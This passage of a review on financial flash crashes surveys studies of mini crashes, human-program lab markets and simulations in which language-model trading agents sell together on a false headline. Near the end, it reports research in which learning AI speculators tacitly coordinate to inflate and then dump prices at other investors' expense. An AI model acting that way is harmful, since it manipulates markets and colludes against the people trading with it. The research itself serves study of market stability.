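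In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched for such moves in US share prices from 2006 to 2011, using records accurate to the millisecond. They counted a crash when a share's price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8 per cent in under 1.5 seconds. They defined spikes the same way, but for rises. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, more than ten per trading day across the market, and some took only 25 milliseconds.

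A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. In many activities, people need at least about one second to notice a signal and physically respond.

Johnson and colleagues then asked whether the shortest events were just faster versions of the longer ones. Over longer periods, the sizes of price moves roughly follow a power law, in which the number of moves above a given size falls by the same factor each time that size doubles. If a quarter as many moves exceed 2 per cent as exceed 1 per cent, a quarter as many will exceed 4 per cent as exceed 2 per cent. The researchers set a minimum duration and tested how well the sizes of all events at least that long fitted this pattern. The fit was good for events longer than a second but broke down quickly as they lowered the minimum, at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They suggested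 that traders respond faster to crashes because most of them own shares and lose money when prices fall.

An earlier version of *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013) inferred that the market changes from a mixture of people and programs to an "all-machine phase" at time scales close to human reaction time.

Their explanation is crowding. In their model, N traders watch the same recent price moves and choose from a limited set of P strategies. If P is much larger than N, few traders use the same strategy and their orders mostly cancel out, leaving a typical imbalance of about √N between buyers and sellers. If P is smaller than N, groups of traders act together, and the imbalance is between about N/√(3P) and √2 times that. With 1,000 traders, the typical imbalance is about 32 when there are plenty of strategies and between 144 and 204 when there are only 16.

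*Brave new world*, Johnson and Zhao's review for the UK government, gives reasons why fast programs might crowd into similar strategies. Code that has to run in milliseconds must be short, which limits its variety. Programmers at different firms have similar training and go to the same conferences, and because firms keep their strategies secret, nobody notices that the strategies match. People would add variety, so a market that became too fast for them would lose some of its protection against crowding. This is an assumption of the model, and the price records don't show who traded or what strategy they used.

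The change near one second is also weaker evidence than it first appears. The data stop at 1.5 seconds, so the events that represent the mixed market lasted only 1 to 1.5 seconds, and people had hardly any time to take part in those either. These events were also much rarer than the short ones. Events of 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as events of 900 to 1,000 milliseconds. A statistical test detects small departures from a power law more easily in a large sample, so the fit may worsen below one second partly because there are more short events. However, Johnson and colleagues reported that other statistical measures showed the same change.

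### One large order or many fast programs

Ten price changes in a tenth of a second could come from many programs reacting to one another, or from a single large sell order that uses up ten small bids within milliseconds. A person could have decided to send that order an hour earlier.

US trading rules make this more likely. When a share trades on several exchanges, the rules protect the best price on each exchange but not the orders waiting behind it. A trader in a hurry can use an intermarket sweep order, which an exchange fills immediately without checking prices elsewhere. The trader must also send orders to take the best prices on the other exchanges. Suppose exchange A has bids for 100 shares each at $50.00, $49.50 and $49.00, while exchange B has bids for 100 at $50.00 and 300 at $49.99. A trader selling 400 shares can send 100 to B and 300 to A. The price on A drops by 2 per cent,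 although B still has a buyer for 300 shares at $49.99.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined 5,140 mini flash crashes from four turbulent months, September to November 2008 and May 2010. They attributed 68 per cent to sweep orders and another 5 per cent to exchanges' automatic routing, and could not classify the rest. For example, on 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 per cent in under 400 milliseconds, then returned to their earlier price. The last 57 of the 58 trades in the fall were marked as sweep orders.

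These marks show how orders reached the exchange but not why traders sent them, so several programs reacting to each other with sweep orders could leave the same marks. The timing is harder for Johnson and colleagues to explain. More than a quarter of the events in six years happened in those four months, but programs were fast for all six years, so speed alone can't explain the concentration.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, looked directly for single large orders. They found 5,529 events in S&P 500 stocks in 2007 and 2008, and measured the biggest single jump in the best bid or ask during each one. In about 60 per cent of the events, one order moved the quote by at least 0.5 per cent. In 40 per cent of crashes and 45 per cent of spikes, one order was enough to meet the 0.8 per cent threshold. The finding shows that most of the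 events did not need a chain of programs reacting to each other. It doesn't show that people caused them, because a program could have sent any of these orders. The data were accurate only to the second, which made it harder to tell what happened within an event.

The same research suggests a simpler reason why Johnson and colleagues found the most events in big banks' shares. Goldman Sachs had 124 events in 2008 and Apple had nine. Goldman's order book had many empty price levels while Apple's was densely filled, so an order of the same size would have moved Goldman's price further.

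More recent data support this. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) studied 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and another 100, mostly the same ones, in 2021, using data timestamped to the millisecond or finer. They counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on a single day, when traders who had bet against certain companies rushed to buy back shares. Spreads began to widen before the events started, and the largest price jumps came after relatively little trading. Most events occurred soon after the market opened at 9:30 or after it closed at 4:00, when few orders are waiting.

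Henrichs and colleagues think that traders cancel orders, leaving gaps in the order book, and that an ordinary market order then makes the price drop across a gap. They had no access to the full order book, so they could not observe the cancellations. If they are right, a sub-second crash is a small case of liquidity evaporation, and it makes little difference whether a person or a program cancelled the bids.

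Prices can also recover without a crowd of fast buyers. A large sell order uses up bids but leaves the offers to sell where they were, so the next buyer may pay close to the old price. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of events had almost fully reversed after a single trade, while about 30 per cent had recovered by less than a fifth even dozens of trades later.

People are too slow to respond during these events, but their earlier orders may still be waiting in the book, so they can be counterparties in a crash that they only learn about afterwards. The evidence favours thin order books over crowds of programs as the usual cause. The events may also thin the books. Golub and colleagues found wider spreads and smaller quantities on offer afterwards, which would make the next event easier to set off.

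### People and programs in the Bristol laboratory

Researchers can't tell from price records who made each trade, but they can in a laboratory. At the University of Bristol, John Cartlidge, Dave Cliff and colleagues built small electronic markets in which six people traded with six programs. Half of each group could only buy and half could only sell. Every few seconds the experimenters gave some traders a permit to buy one unit at or below a set price, or to sell one at or above a set price. Traders kept the difference between the set price and the price they traded at as profit. Each person had a matching program that received identical permits.

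The programs estimated the going price from recent trades, then calculated how much profit to give up for a better chance of a deal. The experimenters set how long each program paused between actions, from a tenth of a second to ten seconds.

Efficiency here is the profit traders made divided by the profit they would have made if every trade had taken place at the price that balances supply and demand. If that price is 200, a buyer with a permit to pay up to 250 could expect to make 50. A buyer who pays 210 instead makes 40, an efficiency of 80 per cent.

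Early results, from seven usable 20-minute sessions with 42 students in 2011, seemed to support the idea of a break at human speed. *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments* (Cartlidge and Cliff, 2018) reports that people reached 96 per cent efficiency against the ten-second programs but only 91 per cent against the fast ones. The programs did about equally well at both speeds. Johnson and colleagues cited the Bristol work in their 2013 paper as support for their theory.

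The programs later turned out to have a fault. They accepted the best price on offer whenever the spread was below 15 per cent, a threshold that was far too high. Cartlidge and Cliff lowered it to 1 per cent and ran 24 new ten-minute sessions in March 2012, with 24 students in four groups. *Evidencing the "Robot Phase Transition" in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets* describes the results, and the table shows the 23 usable sessions. People and programs had identical permits, so if speed made no difference, about half of all trades should have been between two people or between two programs.

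| Programs' sleep time | Sessions | Efficiency of people | Efficiency of programs | Trades between two people or two programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 6 | 97.5% | 99.2% | 58.5% |
| 1 second | 5 | 97.7% | 99.1% | 54.2% |
| 5 seconds | 6 | 97.2% | 99.0% | 53.5% |
| 10 seconds | 6 | 98.1% | 98.5% | 47.5% |

The large gap in efficiency had disappeared, but the fastest programs still tended to trade with each other, leaving people to trade among themselves. Only the 58.5 per cent figure differed from one half by more than chance would explain, and Cartlidge and Cliff describe the change as progressive rather than sudden. Even in the fastest markets, two trades in five were between a person and a program, so these markets were far from an all-machine phase.

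One would expect some separation even without any change in how the market works. The experimenters always issued permits to a buyer and a seller at the same moment, so two fast programs could strike a deal before the people with the same permits had typed a price. The comparison between speeds is also less clear because every program woke early when it received a new permit or a trade took place. Even a "ten-second" program could therefore react at once to the events that mattered most. The 23 sessions also came from only four groups of students, so they amount to fewer than 23 independent tests.

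The faulty programs reduced people's profits only when the programs were fast. Fast programs traded more with one another, so when one made a bad trade, another gained, while people had to trade at the distorted prices. A 2016 pilot study in Ningbo, China, found something similar with a different program that was allowed to make losing offers. Prices settled where they should when the programs acted every ten seconds, but not when they acted every tenth of a second. Cartlidge and Cliff conclude that people can dampen odd behaviour by programs if they have time to respond. This is the most interesting result for markets that people have left, but it rests on a software error and a pilot whose details they had not yet published.

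These markets could not have crashed as the E-mini did. Buyers could never resell, so nobody acted as a market maker, reached an inventory limit or passed unwanted positions on to other traders. The rules also forbade trades at a loss, so the students, who received £25 for turning up and a chance of winning an iPad, had no reason to leave. The design does allow researchers to change the programs' speed while keeping everything else nearly constant, which is not possible on a real exchange.

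### Trading when programs may be present

People may also behave differently if they believe that programs are in the market, even when there are none. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018), in *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, tested this by changing only what people expected. They used a type of laboratory market that usually produces bubbles, in which prices rise far above what the asset will pay out. Bubbles were clearly smaller when people expected programs to take part. One possible reason is that buying an overpriced asset makes sense only if somebody else will pay more for it later, and people may doubt that a program would.

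The effect of expecting trading programs may depend on the market. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat found in 2023 that telling people programs might be present did not affect the quality of prices, and Leal and Hanaki had earlier found the same. Expecting programs can calm people in some settings, but these experiments don't show whether it would make anyone leave in a crash.

Other experiments changed who was trading. Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023), in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, replaced some people with programs that could react faster to public news. Programs that posted limit orders and waited raised the total gains from trade, but the increase went to the programs. Feldman and Friedman (2008) instead added people to a simulated market prone to crashes. Inexperienced people made markets of ten traders less stable, but people made little difference in markets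 of thirty or once they had experience. People earned less than the programs overall but more in the periods with the most crashes. They sold faster after losses, much as the programs did.

Both designs compare markets with more people to markets with fewer. The markets with fewer people had fewer from the start, so their traders don't have to cope with a sudden loss of counterparties or guess why others left.

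### Leaving in the middle of a session

The closest thing to a withdrawal is in *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots* (2024), by Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, who gave people a set of trading programs to use in a market prone to bubbles. People could start, stop and replace their programs at any time, and could still trade by hand. According to *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*, a University of Melbourne summary of the research, bubbles were as large and frequent as in manual-only sessions. In the early periods, however, trading costs were higher and there were sudden crashes and surges not seen in manual trading.

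A participant who starts a program and lets it run unattended has left in one sense, and stopping the program withdraws its orders. But the participants chose when to do these things, so it would be hard to separate the effect of a withdrawal from its cause, as in most real crises. The main comparison was between sessions with and without programs.

None of these experiments removes people partway through and measures how the remaining programs trade. All of them also use simple trading programs, not AI agents built on language models.

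Two participants dropped out of the Bristol experiments by accident, one who fell ill in 2011 and one whose trading screen crashed in 2012. Cartlidge and Cliff reasonably discarded both sessions, since they were studying markets with equal numbers of people and programs. An experiment on exit would have to remove people deliberately, at random moments, from a market where the remaining traders can buy, resell and lose money.

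## Simulated markets of learning and language-model agents

In a simulation, researchers can remove any trader at any moment, then run the same crash again with that trader present. The results depend heavily on who else is in the market. Most simulations of trading agents include a counterparty that always takes the other side of their trades, so they omit part of what happens in a real crash.

### Rebuilding the 2010 crash from rules

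*High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2024) simulates the E-mini market of 6 May 2010 with an order book and software traders that follow fixed rules. Each step represents a tenth of a second. Fundamental traders compare the price with an underlying value, one group follows shorter price trends and another follows longer ones, noise traders buy and sell at random, and market makers post bids and offers.

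The fundamental traders stand in for slower buyers, many of them human. Each can act only once every ten seconds, while market makers can act at every step. One part of their demand grows in proportion to the gap between price and value, and another grows with the cube of that gap. If the gap doubles, the second part grows eightfold, so these traders buy heavily after a deep fall. A market maker that reaches its inventory limit cancels its orders, sells at whatever price it can get until its position returns to a safe size, and then stops trading for a set time.

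Gao and colleagues added a large seller that followed the same volume rule as the mutual fund group's program. In the first 11 minutes the market makers absorbed the selling and the price fell by 2.6 per cent. Then many of them reached their limits and began selling to those that were still quoting. Those soon reached their limits too. The price fell another 4.2 per cent in 90 seconds, and for a while the order book contained no bids.

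The researchers built much of this into the model, since the market makers' withdrawal was one of its rules. They fitted the model to trading on the morning of 6 May, then adjusted the seller, the inventory limit and how often the fundamental traders acted until the afternoon looked realistic. Their seller had 120,000 contracts to sell, compared with the real seller's 75,000. The close match with the actual price chart is therefore weak evidence about what caused the crash. Changing one setting at a time is more informative, because the researchers did not write the effects of those changes directly into the rules.

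Raising the inventory limit made the crash deeper up to about 8,000 contracts per market maker, and shallower beyond that. A market maker with a higher limit buys more before it stops, but then has more to sell. A higher limit helps only when it is so high that few market makers reach it. Gao and colleagues think real market makers are below the turning point, and suggest that regulators could limit their positions. The 2010 records support their view of where real market makers are, since even the E-mini's 16 HFTs combined held well under 8,000 contracts. But those HFTs kept trading throughout the fall, whereas nearly all the simulated market makers stopped, so a cap might achieve less in the real market.

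The crash also became shallower when fundamental traders acted more often, and shrank to a small shock when they could act as often as the market makers. Gao and colleagues see this as evidence that crashes come from a mismatch in speed. However, at a given price, a fundamental trader has the same chance of buying each time it acts, no matter how often it acts, so one that acts ten times as often buys about ten times as much. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the crash was deeper because buyers were too slow or because there were too few of them.

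The simulated fundamental traders also have information that real buyers lacked. Gao and colleagues estimated the underlying value by smoothing the day's actual prices, using prices from both before and after each moment. At the bottom of the crash, the estimate therefore already reflects some of the recovery, which real buyers at 2:45 p.m. did not know about. The simulated traders also always treat their data as correct and stay in the market.

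In a separate test with price shocks lasting seconds, the frequency of fundamental traders made no obvious difference. This fits the earlier evidence that such crashes end before slower buyers can respond.

### Four hundred agents and one false headline

Gao and colleagues decided in advance when each trader would sell, but when the traders are language models, researchers have to measure this. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena did so for GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They presented each model with 108 market situations, three times each. The model held 300 shares, was shown recent prices and its own profit or loss, and could buy, sell or hold. Half of the situations included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

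DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77 per cent of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Without the report, Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini often bought after a fall but sometimes sold if it had a loss.

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a single stock with a constant value of $100. There were up to 800 agents, each with 300 shares, and each bought or sold with the probabilities measured for one of the models. Each agent decided once every 240 seconds, about as long as a well-known trading system built on language models takes to decide. The agents did not all decide at the same moment.

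Value traders take the other side. They buy 80 shares per second for every dollar the price is below $100, and they never run out of money or leave. A formula moves the price according to the balance of orders, with no market maker involved. Each order moves the price up to five times as much when prices have recently been volatile. This imitates a thinner market, although no participant decides to withdraw.

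The value traders' rule largely determines how far the price falls. They buy about 80 more shares per second for each dollar the price drops, so if someone sells 200 shares per second, the price has to fall by about $2.50 before they buy all of them. Wang and Saxena tested two large sales. The smaller, 120,000 shares in ten minutes, was at that rate and lowered the price by 2.6 per cent when no agents were present. The larger, 220,000 shares in five minutes, was about 733 shares per second, which implies a fall of $9.17. The simulated fall was 9.2 per cent, close to the size of the 2010 crash.

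The false report lowered the price by 0.1 per cent when there were no agents. With 200 DeepSeek agents, it caused a crash of at least 5 per cent in 92 per cent of runs, and with 300 or more agents of any of the three models, it caused one in every run. With 400 agents, the price fell by about 9.6 per cent on average. Together those agents owned 120,000 shares, the same number as were sold in the smaller sale, but most of the agents sold within four minutes instead of ten. Each agent also sold its whole holding in one order, so a few orders arriving close together could push the price down further.

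Agents could also make a fall worse without any news. In the larger sale, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent, because they sold when falling prices gave them losses. Luna agents did not deepen it, since Luna did not react to prices alone. Each measured probability came from only nine answers, but when Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, most of the falls with DeepSeek agents were between 15.8 and 18.1 per cent. They also had Luna decide live for each agent after the false report, and the market crashed about as often as with the measured probabilities.

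### Fewer buyers from the start

Wang and Saxena ran the same market with half and with double the value traders' demand, though they did not remove anyone partway through. Halving the demand resembles losing half of the market's fundamental buyers, whether those buyers are people or programs. The table gives the average fall at its deepest, in per cent, with DeepSeek agents.

| Value traders' demand | Smaller sale, no agents | Smaller sale, 400 agents | Larger sale, no agents | Larger sale, 400 agents |
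|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5.1 | 18.0 | 18.4 | 31.6 |
| Standard | 2.6 | 6.6 | 9.2 | 17.3 |
| Double | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 8.6 |

Without agents, halving the number of buyers doubles the fall, as the arithmetic above predicts. With agents, it nearly triples the fall from the smaller sale, because a deeper fall causes more agents to sell and fewer buyers can absorb their shares. The agents add 4 percentage points to the fall in the standard market and almost 13 when half the buyers are missing. This is the clearest result in these simulations on how missing counterparties affect a market of AI agents. But the simulations give the missing buyers no reason to leave, and the remaining buyers do not become more cautious as the price drops.

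### Timing, smaller orders and different models

Real agents would not act in sync or always sell everything at once, so Wang and Saxena varied both behaviors, using DeepSeek's decisions as the baseline.

| Change | Crashes after the false report, 200 agents | Crashes after the false report, 400 agents | Fall in the larger sale, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Decision times vary from 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
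| Each sale split into two orders | 13–17% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% | 11.2% |
| Equal mix of the three models | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five investor personalities | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |

Different decision times helped most after the false report, because they spread the sales over a longer period. Even with them, 600 agents crashed the market in 97 per cent of runs. Mixing models made almost no difference after the report, since all three usually sold in response to it. It did reduce the damage in the larger sale, where a third of the agents followed Luna and ignored price changes.

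A sentence added to each agent's instructions gave it an investor personality, such as a buy-and-hold saver or a momentum trader. This made some agents less likely to sell on the report. But the momentum traders sold when prices fell, so a population of Luna agents that had previously added nothing to the larger sale now deepened it from 9.2 to 12.7 per cent. Variety helps only if the new types are less likely to sell than the old ones in the situation that arises.

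The price fell further when agents made decisions more often, because they saw the decline sooner and could sell before the value traders had responded. With 400 DeepSeek agents deciding every 60 seconds, the larger sale lowered the price by 35.9 per cent.

Four hundred agents is a small number, but the market was also small. When Wang and Saxena made it five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to crash it in every run. That is about 1 per cent of the number of accounts traded by AI agents that the US broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. All 1,500 would have to hold the same share and act on the same model's decisions. This condition is hard to meet for a large company's stock, but easier for that of a fashionable small company.

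### Halts and loss limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published agent designs and found none that describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to respond. They tested two controls that do not wait for the model. An automatic freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall in price. Hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3 per cent of the value of a full holding.

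| 400 DeepSeek agents | False report | Smaller sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Both | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

With both controls, no headline run crashed and the agents no longer made either sale worse. The hard limits are less effective against the false report because many agents sell before any of them has lost money. (The 6.7 per cent here comes from more runs than the 6.6 per cent in the earlier table.)

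The effect of a limit depends heavily on whether it stops an agent from trading, which removes a seller, or sells the agent's shares, which adds one. When Wang and Saxena replaced the hard limit with a stop-loss, which sells an agent's shares once it has lost 3 per cent, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each round of sales pushed more agents to the same threshold, much as in Morris and Shin's model of traders with similar loss limits.

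They also simulated a trading pause like the one US exchanges apply to shares in large companies, which starts when the price stays at the edge of a 5 per cent band around its recent average. The pause never started in 300 main runs, because the agents' sales were spread over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. It did start in the larger sale, where it reduced the price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3 to 12.9 per cent.

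The freeze's drawback is that it also stops agents on quiet days. In an hour without a shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents about 0.6 times and Gemini agents 2.4 times, because the Gemini agents' own trading moved the price more. However, the controls saved the agents' investors money even when the share's value really did fall by 8 per cent, because agents without controls pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 per cent below the new value.

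These results depend on the agents mostly selling during a crash while the value traders keep buying, so that freezing the agents removes sell orders and leaves the bids in place. On 6 May 2010, by contrast, the trading firms' automatic pauses removed bids as well. If AI agents did much of the buying in a market, the same freeze could deepen a fall. The simulated agents also restart automatically after ten minutes, whereas the real firms waited for a person to decide whether to resume.

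### Acting alike without reacting to each other

A thousand agents built on the same model may sell together even if none of them notices the others. This is herding caused by shared models, and each agent would have sold on its own. In contagion, an agent leaves or sells only because others have done so. The sales after the false report were mostly herding. Much of the extra damage in the larger sale was contagion, since each agent's order lowered the price and made the next agent more likely to sell. No market maker withdrew in either case.

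Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similarly seven language models traded in 64 situations. They set aside the part of each trade that the gap between price and value could explain. The remaining part was correlated across models, and more strongly among models that did better on general tests of ability. Sharing a developer made no significant difference to the correlation. The analysis compared 21 pairs of models, but the same models appear in several pairs, so the statistical evidence is weaker than 21 independent comparisons would give.

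Correlation limits how far the agents' errors can cancel out. If each agent's unexplained trading has variance σ² and any two agents have correlation ρ, the variance of the average over N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which gives these values:

| Number of agents | Variance if independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
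|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

A hundred agents are therefore hardly steadier than ten. Whether this is harmful depends on what the agents have in common. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which the share's true value jumped twice, and gradually replaced random traders with language models. The price followed the value more closely as language models made up more of the market. But when every agent also read commentary claiming that the published value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, the price error rose to between five and seven times that of a market with only random traders.

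At full participation, every trader in this market is a language model except the market maker. The market maker takes the other side of every order at a fixed spread of 0.5 per cent, has no inventory limit and can't leave. The random traders are not meant to represent people, who might have recognised that the commentary was wrong. The experiment shows that agents can keep prices accurate without humans when their information is good. Because the market maker always trades, the experiment can't test whether agents would still find trading partners when their information is bad.

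### Household savings under the same rules

Shared rules can matter more than shared models. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) modelled AI agents managing household savings across 20 large US shares. The agents are programs that follow set rules, but their opinions are about as correlated as those Ross and colleagues measured. At chatbot companies' current market shares, the agents' views vary about as much as those of two independent investors, however many clients have agents.

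Many of the agents also follow rules meant to limit their clients' risk. One rule reduces shareholdings when prices become volatile, so a client with a 12 per cent volatility target would hold half as many shares if measured volatility rose to 24 per cent. Another halves the holding after a 15 per cent loss. Because all the agents watch the same prices and estimate volatility in the same way, they tend to sell at the same time.

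Kohli found that replacing today's dominant AI provider with ten equal providers made no measurable difference to the worst 1 per cent of five-day price moves that the agents caused. Agents that hold the same opinion about individual companies mostly sell one company's shares to buy another's, which distorts those two prices but does not lower the whole market. Having more providers did help when one provider made an error. A mistaken view at a provider with 80 per cent of clients lowered the market by about 1.05 per cent, compared with 0.19 per cent for a provider with 10 per cent of clients.

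Varying the risk rules worked better. Giving clients different volatility targets and loss thresholds reduced the worst moves by 52 per cent, and spreading each trade over five days reduced them by 24 per cent. Combining both with a cap on the agents' share of trading reduced them by 63 per cent, at no measurable cost to clients.

The model also replays past crises with agents added. If agents had managed a tenth of the market in 2020, these 20 shares would have fallen about 8.6 percentage points more than the 39.7 per cent they actually fell. In 2008 the low point would have been 1.5 points shallower, because the agents sold early and had started to buy back by then. Their effect was worst in fast falls, which would also leave human investors the least time to step in.

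Most of this selling was a common response to volatility that the agents had not caused, rather than contagion. Kohli's index, which forecasts the worst moves from the agents' trading and public prices, worked just as well without the term for how far their sales lead to further sales. A formula represents everyone else in the market. It moves the price with the square root of the agents' unabsorbed orders, and more strongly when prices are volatile. No person or firm decides whether to buy from the agents, so none can refuse. Kohli acknowledges that real traders who anticipated the agents' sales could cushion them or sell first.

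### Leaving because others leave

The most direct test of contagious exit is a game about an investment fund. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, had AI investors choose between taking their money out now and waiting. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, and the investors who stay bear that loss. With N investors, of whom W leave, each one who stays receives

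[(N − W(1 + λ)) / (N − W)] × R₁Rθ,

where R₁ is what leavers receive, Rθ is the return on the remaining investment, and λ is the extra share of assets the fund has to sell to raise the money. Suppose there are 100 investors, of whom 60 are free to leave, and R₁ is 1, Rθ is 1.2 and λ is 0.5.

| Investors who leave | Paid to each leaver | Paid to each who stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
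| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Leaving is a strategic complement here, meaning that each investor has more reason to leave when more of the others do. An investor who expects fewer than 25 others to leave should stay, and one who expects more should leave. The two stable outcomes are that all 60 investors stay or all 60 leave.

Anand and colleagues compared language models with Q-learning agents, which keep a table of the payoff they expect from each action in each situation and update it after every result. Both kinds left when the investment was clearly bad and stayed when it was clearly good. In less clear cases, the Q-learning agents settled on a shared rule and left or stayed together. Some of the language models left while others stayed, because they formed different beliefs about what the other agents would do.

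Shared models look less dangerous here than in the headline experiment. Agents with the same model made the same choice when the news favored one option, but not when each agent's best choice depended on what the others chose. When the language models each received a slightly different private estimate of the investment's prospects, their choices moved close to the cut-off that economic theory predicts.

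The Q-learning agents left too often when the investment could fail completely, even though its average return was unchanged. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, in which an agent that stays and loses everything early on lowers its estimate of the value of staying, rarely stays again, and so never learns that staying usually pays. A trading agent that learned this way could stay out of a market long after conditions improved. This would be another cause of the slow return to the market that Aldridge's model derives from market makers' profits.

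The game had no human players, and its benchmark is a theory of rational investors, so it can't show whether AI investors would run sooner than human ones. In the game, the fund has to pay everyone who leaves, and the cost of selling its assets does not rise as more investors leave. In a real market, the fund would need to find buyers for those assets, and the buyers might be leaving too.

### Market makers that can refuse to quote

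Simulated market makers usually have to quote prices, but *Robust Market Making* (2025) describes trained ones that can refuse. One could quote both a buying and a selling price or nothing, while another could also quote on only one side. The paper concludes that the freedom to refuse is an effective way to reduce risk. However, each market maker trained alone against an opponent that represented the whole rest of the market, so it had no rival to follow out of the market, and nobody measured customers' losses from missing quotes.

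No published experiment appears to have let language models set a market maker's quotes and recorded when they withdrew them. The tools seem to exist, since Anand and colleagues mention a 2025 simulator by Alejandro Lopez-Lira in which language models trade with market makers. Such an experiment would be the closest counterpart to the 2010 evidence, because selling shares and ceasing to bid are different decisions. A model that sells on every alarming headline might still quote a wide spread, or it might stop quoting at the first sign of volatility.

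The agents trained on real cryptocurrency prices do not fill this gap. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, the companion study to Aldridge's model, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained three types of agent on hourly prices of three tokens from March 2024 to February 2026. Herd-followers earned a reward for trading with the trend, "manipulators" for trading often, and "rational" agents for steady profits. The herd-followers had the most frequent spells of heavy losses, but these were short, while the manipulators had the fewest and longest spells. These are impressions from charts of one training run per setting, and they concern the agents' own profits, not the stability of the market.

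The agents trained separately on past prices that their orders could not change. The researchers left out market makers and assumed that a liquidity pool would accept every trade, so nobody, human or otherwise, could leave in response to the agents. One result does resemble an exit: on two of the three tokens, a rational agent learned to hold nothing. The researchers reasonably treated this as a training failure caused by too strong a penalty for volatility, but it suggests how an agent trained to avoid risk might leave a market for good without being told to.

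### Speculators that plan their exit

Traders may also leave together because they profit from it. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes joint experiments with Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which learning agents replaced well-informed speculators. The simplest agents, which only reacted to past results, learned to trade less aggressively against each other. This raised their profits but made the market less liquid. When random trading was light, each agent held back because trading aggressively would trigger aggressive trading by the others. When random trading was heavy, the agents stopped trading aggressively after a few bad results, much like the investors who left the fund too often.

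More advanced agents could plan by predicting how an action now would affect later prices. Without communicating, they bought together after good news, pushing the price above the asset's new value, then sold together as the price came back down. Their profits came from investors who buy because the price is rising. According to the abstract of *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, published by Luohan Academy, arbitrageurs are also present, but limits on their trading prevent them from stopping the bubble.

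No speculator in such a coordinated sale is afraid or reacting to a shock, although the many sellers and rapid fall in price look like panic from outside. The trend-following investors on the other side of the trade could represent people, but they follow a rule and can't learn to stay away. Real investors who lost money in several such bubbles might stop chasing them, which would remove the speculators' profits. Goldstein argues that experiments on AI agents carry over to real markets more easily than experiments on people, because the agents can't tell a simulation from a real market. That may be true of the agents, but the behavior of the investors they learn to exploit is still assumed.

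Goldstein expects people to remain in markets alongside AI because, although algorithms are better at learning from prices, people have information that algorithms lack. One example is the oil traders' knowledge of how full the tanks at Cushing were.

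## What trading halts, quoting duties and hard limits have achieved

In a crash, people can use knowledge that programs lack only if they have time to act. Five weeks after the crash of 6 May 2010, US regulators approved a five-minute pause for shares whose price moved too fast. Over the next two years they banned stub quotes, tightened brokers' controls on automated orders and rewrote the rules for halting the whole market.

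### Price bands and market-wide halts

The first rule paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) criticises the rule because a single mistaken trade could start a pause, and trading then stopped for the full five minutes even if buyers returned at once. Moise (2023) adds that large companies' shares were halted too often and that the auctions after the halts worked poorly.

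The SEC approved a replacement for this rule on 31 May 2012, according to its *Investor Bulletin*, and exchanges began to adopt it in 2013. The new rule, called limit up-limit down, bars trades outside a price band that typically extends 5 per cent above and below a share's average price over the previous five minutes.

Suppose the average is $40, so the band runs from $38 to $42. The order book has bids for 300 shares at $39, 200 at $38.20 and 500 at $30, and someone sends a market order to sell 1,000. The first 500 shares sell, but the exchange won't match the rest with the $30 bid, so they wait as an offer at $38. Trading continues if buyers take them within 15 seconds, a grace period mentioned in NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity*. Otherwise it pauses for five minutes, during which people and programs can still enter and cancel orders. Under the 2010 rule, the sale at $30 would have gone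 through before the pause began.

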